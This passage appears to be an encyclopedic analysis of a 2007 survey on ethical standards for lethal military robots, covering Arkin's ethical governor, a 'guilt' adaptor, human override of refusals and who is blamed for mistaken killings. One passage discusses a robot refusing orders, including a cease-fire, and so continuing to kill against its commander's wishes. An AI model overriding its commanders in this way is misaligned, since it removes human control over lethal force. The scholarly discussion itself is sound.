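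It also matters which orders the robot can refuse. If it can refuse only orders to fire, a human and the robot must both approve before it fires, and someone who strongly favors human control could welcome the extra check. If it can also refuse an order to cease fire, it may keep killing against its commander's wishes. The question covered both cases, but the second is much harder to reconcile with human control. The rest of the survey also counts against the inference, since acceptance of killing fell from 56% for a robot under human authority to 33% for an autonomous one. The 59% figure does show that most respondents did not want unconditional obedience.

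Moshkina and Arkin did not ask whether a human soldier should be able to refuse an unethical order, so it is unclear how many of the 25% who disagreed objected specifically to refusal by a machine. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan asked whether a robot has a right to refuse an unethical order and answered "an unequivocal yes". They did not cite the survey and based their answer on military doctrine, which requires members of the armed forces to obey only lawful orders.

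However, an order can be unethical without being unlawful. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, distinguish orders that are manifestly unlawful or break the rules of engagement from orders that merely appear immoral. A robot that refuses only unlawful orders needs a usable version of the law. To refuse lawful orders on moral grounds, it would need moral standards, which would come from its designers. Only 60% of respondents had included additional moral standards in ethical conduct for a robot.

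### The ethical governor

The ethical governor was Arkin's attempt to build a robot that could refuse to fire. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner described it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012) as a component placed between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor works through several checks:

1. It turns data from sensors and other sources into simple statements, such as that the target is inside a permitted zone or near a medical facility.
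2. It compares these statements with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack in the mission's rules of engagement. If there is none, it blocks the attack, even if the law would permit it.
4. It searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be too great for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

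In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a zone where it was allowed to attack. The control software proposed an attack, but the governor treated the cemetery as protected cultural property, blocked the attack and reported the reason so that the human commander could be told.

The governor mainly addresses compliance. It adds a stricter rule by requiring an obligation to attack as well as permission, but it does little about mistaken identity because it takes the robot's identification of targets as an input. If the robot misidentified mourners as fighters somewhere other than a cemetery, the governor could approve an attack on them. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that sufficiently accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but assumed it would eventually be possible. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA,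 2017), Arkin wrote that ethical software was probably still a decade or two away from battlefield use.

Arkin and colleagues let a human override the governor's refusal and set aside the robot's ethical limits, but only after a warning and an explicit acceptance of responsibility. The robot could never set the limits aside itself. This arrangement gives a human the final decision, whereas Arkin and Moshkina's reading of the survey suggests putting ethical conduct above human control.

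Arkin's final report treats the survey and the software as separate tasks and doesn't credit the survey with shaping the governor.

### Judging the same act by a human and a machine

The survey asked about standards in the abstract, but later experiments asked people to judge a specific decision made by either a human or a robot. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), by Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues, reported two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the scenario, a human or a robot could save several people by taking an action that would kill one. Participants held the robot to a different standard from the human. They expected it more strongly to make the sacrifice, and they blamed it more if it did not.

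In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Scheutz and Stuti Thapa Magar moved to a military setting. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. More than 80% of the participants who were comfortable judging the machines said the machines should launch the strike, and participants applied the same norm to the human pilot. Blame still differed between humans and machines, depending on whether they launched or cancelled the strike.

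These results make the 66% harder to interpret. People who want a robot to meet a "higher" standard may not want it to be more reluctant to kill. They may also think a human and a machine should do the same thing but blame them differently afterward. In the drone experiments, only 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI system, and only 51% about the autonomous drone. The 2007 question concealed this difficulty because Moshkina and Arkin asked people to suppose that robots could act ethically, so even respondents who thought the idea made no sense may have answered.

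### Sympathy, guilt and anger

Respondents also considered whether five emotions could be beneficial for a military robot, if it were possible for one to have them.

| Emotion | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 59% | 22% |
| Guilt | 49% | 33% |
| Fear | 36% | 45% |
| Happiness | 28% | 38% |
| Anger | 11% | 75% |

Moshkina and Arkin concluded that people might be open to emotions that made robots more humane and more responsible for their actions. Support for sympathy and guilt was highest among the public (65% and 54%) and lowest among the military (50% and 40%). The rejection of anger fits Arkin's argument that robots could behave better than soldiers because they would not act out of rage. He made the same argument about fear, yet more than a third of respondents thought fear could be useful. They may have been thinking of caution, but the questionnaire did not explain what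 it would mean for a machine to have an emotion. An average of 7.5% chose "No Opinion/Don't Know" on these items.

Arkin later built a version of guilt, which he called the ethical adaptor. The "guilt" was a number that changed the robot's behaviour, and Arkin and colleagues stressed that the robot would not feel anything. After each attack, the robot compared the actual harm with its own forecast. If the harm was significantly worse than expected, the adaptor added to the guilt score according to the formula

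guilt added = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is a weighted total of the harm done, including casualties and damage beyond what the target's importance allowed, and *θ* is a threshold set for each robot. The factor *a* runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for more important missions. The score could only rise during a mission unless an operator intervened. As it rose, the adaptor switched off the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum score it switched off every weapon, leaving the robot to do jobs such as reconnaissance.

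In one simulation, a robot dropped a guided bomb after predicting no civilian harm, but the bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. The deaths added 2 to the total, the underestimate of casualties added 50, and the underestimate of building damage added 25. With *a* at 0.75 and no threshold, these give 57.75 points out of a maximum of 100. Only 1.5 of those points came from the deaths themselves, so two deaths within the limits allowed for the target would have added little or nothing. Arkin and colleagues described the weights as arbitrary placeholders, but the example shows how much the meaning of "guilt" depends on numbers a designer chooses.

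The system did not include sympathy, the emotion respondents favoured most. Arkin and colleagues explained that few usable models of compassion existed and argued that a robot obeying the laws of war would in effect show compassion, because those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add sympathy and compassion later for non-military uses such as care for children and the elderly. He did not cite the survey as a reason for choosing guilt, but Moshkina and Arkin did cite his 2007 report on the software to explain why they had asked about emotions.

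## Who was held responsible for mistaken killings

Most respondents blamed the soldier for a mistaken killing, whether the soldier fired the weapon or controlled the robot that did. When an autonomous robot made the mistake, the list of answers did not include a soldier, and respondents mainly blamed higher-level military authorities (77%) and the robot's designer (71%). Only 41% blamed the robot itself.

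### Three questions about a life taken in error

Moshkina and Arkin asked how far various parties "could" be responsible for a mistaken killing by a soldier, by a robot as an extension of a soldier and by an autonomous robot. Respondents rated each party separately on a five-point scale from "Very Significantly" to "Not at All", so the percentages in a column can add up to more than 100%. The table shows the share who chose "Significantly" or "Very Significantly".

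| Party | Soldier's error | Error by a robot as an extension | Autonomous robot's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier, or soldier controlling the robot | 86% | 89% | Not offered |
| Higher-level military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Robot designer | Not offered | 40% | 71% |
| Robot itself | Not offered | 18% | 41% |

Respondents held a soldier no less responsible for a mistaken killing carried out through a robot than for one carried out directly. They were sharply divided on the autonomous robot, with 41% holding it significantly responsible, 41% answering "Not at All", and 13% choosing an answer in between. Among roboticists, 40% blamed the autonomous robot. In their paper on this group, Moshkina and Arkin called it somewhat surprising that roboticists placed any blame on robots.

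The military group generally assigned the least blame. Its figure was the lowest of the four groups in nine of the twelve ratings, including those for a soldier's own error (80%, compared with 86% to 88% in the other groups). The pattern was less consistent for the autonomous robot.

| Community type | Higher-level military | Designer | Politicians | Robot itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 79% | 75% | 61% | 45% |
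| Roboticists | 79% | 71% | 60% | 40% |
| Policymakers | 79% | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| Military | 71% | 72% | 53% | 33% |

People with military experience were the least likely to blame military authorities, and policymakers were the least likely to blame politicians. Roboticists, however, blamed designers, who belong to their own profession, about as often as the other groups did.

Roboticists raised in the United States assigned less responsibility than those raised elsewhere. On a scale from 1 ("Very Significantly") to 5 ("Not at All"), the two groups' averages across all parties were 2.33 and 1.86 for a soldier's error, 3.0 and 2.4 for an error by a robot acting as an extension of a soldier, and 2.5 and 2.2 for an autonomous robot's error (p < 0.001 in each case). The groups did not differ significantly over the soldier controlling a robot or over the autonomous robot itself, so they disagreed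 mostly about people further from the killing.

### Whether blame follows control

Moshkina and Arkin concluded that the less control a soldier has, the more responsibility the robot and its designer should bear. Between the two questions, blame rose by 31 points for the designer and 23 for the robot, which seems to support this conclusion. But the researchers had both changed the robot's autonomy and removed the soldier, whom respondents had blamed most.

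Removing the soldier from the list made sense, because by definition no soldier controls an autonomous robot. But someone still has to give the robot its mission, and the list had no entry for a commander who ordered the deployment. Respondents who wanted to blame that commander had to either blame someone else or choose "higher-level military authorities", which could equally mean generals far from the battlefield.

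The totals are consistent with blame shifting from the soldier to the remaining parties. For an error by a robot acting as an extension of the soldier, 89% of respondents held the soldier significantly responsible. The soldier was not among the parties considered for an autonomous robot's error, and the percentages for the other four rose by a combined 73 points. On average, respondents held about 2.6 parties significantly responsible in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

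Two results suggest that the list isn't the whole explanation. Adding the designer and the robot to the list for the second question barely changed the figures for the soldier, military authorities and politicians, so respondents weren't simply dividing a fixed amount of blame. If respondents had only wanted a substitute for the soldier, the obvious choice would have been the soldier's superiors, who gained only 9 points. Superiors had less room to rise than designers, but they gained less than a third of the points available to them, while designers gained about half.

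Two later studies suggest that removing the soldier would shift blame to the remaining humans, but their results differ on whether it would also shift blame to the robot. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the other was a human or a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a story about harm involving an AI system lowered ratings of the human user but left ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

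There is better evidence that autonomy itself makes people blame a robot more. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* cites an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more for an error when the researchers described it as autonomous, though still less than they blamed humans. The increase in responsibility assigned to the designer is harder to attribute to autonomy. In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions a human overseer could take affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the overseer and the system, but not to the developer.

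*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey on surgical robots in which respondents could always hold the human responsible. Even when the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was the most common answer (39.5%), ahead of the manufacturer (25.1%) and the hospital (21.3%). The comparison with war is loose because a surgeon has a duty to a particular patient, but many respondents to the 2007 survey would probably have blamed a commander if that had been an option.

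### What "responsible" could mean

The 2007 question also did not specify whether respondents were rating causal, moral or legal responsibility. Suppose an autonomous robot shoots and kills a farmer because of a software fault that no reasonable test would have found. The robot is causally responsible because it fired the shot. Nobody may be morally to blame if the designer and the commander were both careful. A court might still hold the manufacturer legally liable and order it to pay the family.

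Two respondents who agreed on the facts could answer "Very Significantly" and "Not at All" about the robot's responsibility if the first was thinking about causes and the second about moral blame. This may partly explain the even split over the autonomous robot. People also treat blame and payment differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

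Respondents also had to imagine what caused the error. The designer would be responsible for a programming mistake, and the commander for a reckless mission. Because the question was about who "could" be responsible, a high rating might mean only that respondents thought the party would be to blame in some cases.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The survey is evidence about whom people blame. It can't settle who deserves blame, which was the subject of an argument that the philosopher Robert Sparrow published in the same year. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that nobody could justly bear moral and legal responsibility for the crime:

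1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Without this, Sparrow wrote, we treat our enemies "like vermin".
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the military of the weapon's limitations, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
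3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires the ability to suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that are too autonomous for anyone else to be responsible for their choices, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. He compared them to child soldiers, who make real decisions without fully understanding their moral significance. An army could still declare an officer responsible for such a machine's choices, but Sparrow thought this would be unfair to the officer. He agreed that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target,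 because the officer accepts that risk by firing.

Kevin Schieman rejects the third step. In *The Soldier's Share*, he argues that those who kill in war always share responsibility with those who send them, and that the same principle covers machines. He gives the example of Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family. Green had told his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his leaders kept him on duty. Although Green acted on his own, Schieman holds his leaders partly to blame because they left in place a man who was plainly unable to kill only legitimate targets.

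Similarly, under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded that it would happen, and did not take all feasible steps to stop it. Schieman applies this principle to Captor, a US Navy mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could mistake its target, so commanders were responsible for placing it where it was unlikely to hit civilian ships. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also draws on the military chain of command to respond to Sparrow.

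Command responsibility covers the commander who sends out a poorly tested robot or uses it in a crowded city. It is less useful when a carefully tested robot does something nobody had reason to expect. Schieman accepts that this places a heavy burden on commanders and answers the charge of unfairness with "so much the worse for fairness". But Sparrow also allowed that some accidents in war leave nobody to blame, and he objected to weapons for which this is typical. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often wrongful killings by autonomous weapons would be unforeseeable, and on whether choosing to use an unpredictable weapon is itself blameworthy.

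Most respondents to the 2007 survey blamed the people who command and build autonomous robots. That fits Schieman's view, but Sparrow could answer that blaming people for what they couldn't control is the injustice he feared.

### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's own answer to Sparrow was a piece of software. Arkin and colleagues described a "responsibility advisor" that would make a human operator accept responsibility before a robot left on a mission. A prototype took the operator through five steps:

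1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the system checks that they are authorised.
2. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved.
3. The system displays each obligation to use lethal force in plain language, along with related cases from the news. The operator must accept the obligations one by one.
4. The operator reviews and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since their training.
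5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the ethical governor. Arkin and colleagues also proposed requiring two people to authorise any override of the robot's ethical limits, and having the system report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person could stop the robot from firing.

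The paper cites the survey of roboticists only for its definitions of the two kinds of robot and does not mention whom respondents blamed. Arkin and colleagues use these definitions to argue that an override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, which makes the operator fully responsible.

A signed acceptance would make it easier to find the person who sent the robot, and nobody could later claim not to have known its instructions. But it would not give that person more control over what the robot does, and Sparrow's objection was about control. Arkin and colleagues partly avoided the problem by keeping hard-to-inspect learning systems out of the robot's ethical software, so that humans could examine its rules. They conceded that it would be "naïve" to say the advisor solves every problem of responsibility. In their test, an experimenter played an untrained user in two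 scenarios and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. The test did not show whether operators would make better decisions.

### Blame when a commander is on the list

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) turned Sparrow's scenario into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants read about either a human pilot or an AI pilot, then rated the causal and moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

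Participants held an AI pilot less morally responsible than a human pilot, and they held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so blame appears to have shifted from the pilot to the general. This strengthens the suspicion that the 2007 list left out someone many respondents would have blamed.

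On average, participants also rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, even though they answered a separate question about causal responsibility. Sparrow's claim that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine was wrong about these participants. The result also makes it less likely that the 41% who blamed the autonomous robot in 2007 were all thinking only of what caused the death.

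Kneer and Christen tested a deliberate crime, and people may judge a commander less harshly for a robot's mistake. Research outside the military suggests that working with a machine can still increase a human's share of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's partner was an AI than when it was another human. The 2007 figures for higher-level military authorities were also higher for an autonomous robot's mistake (77%) than for a soldier's (71%).
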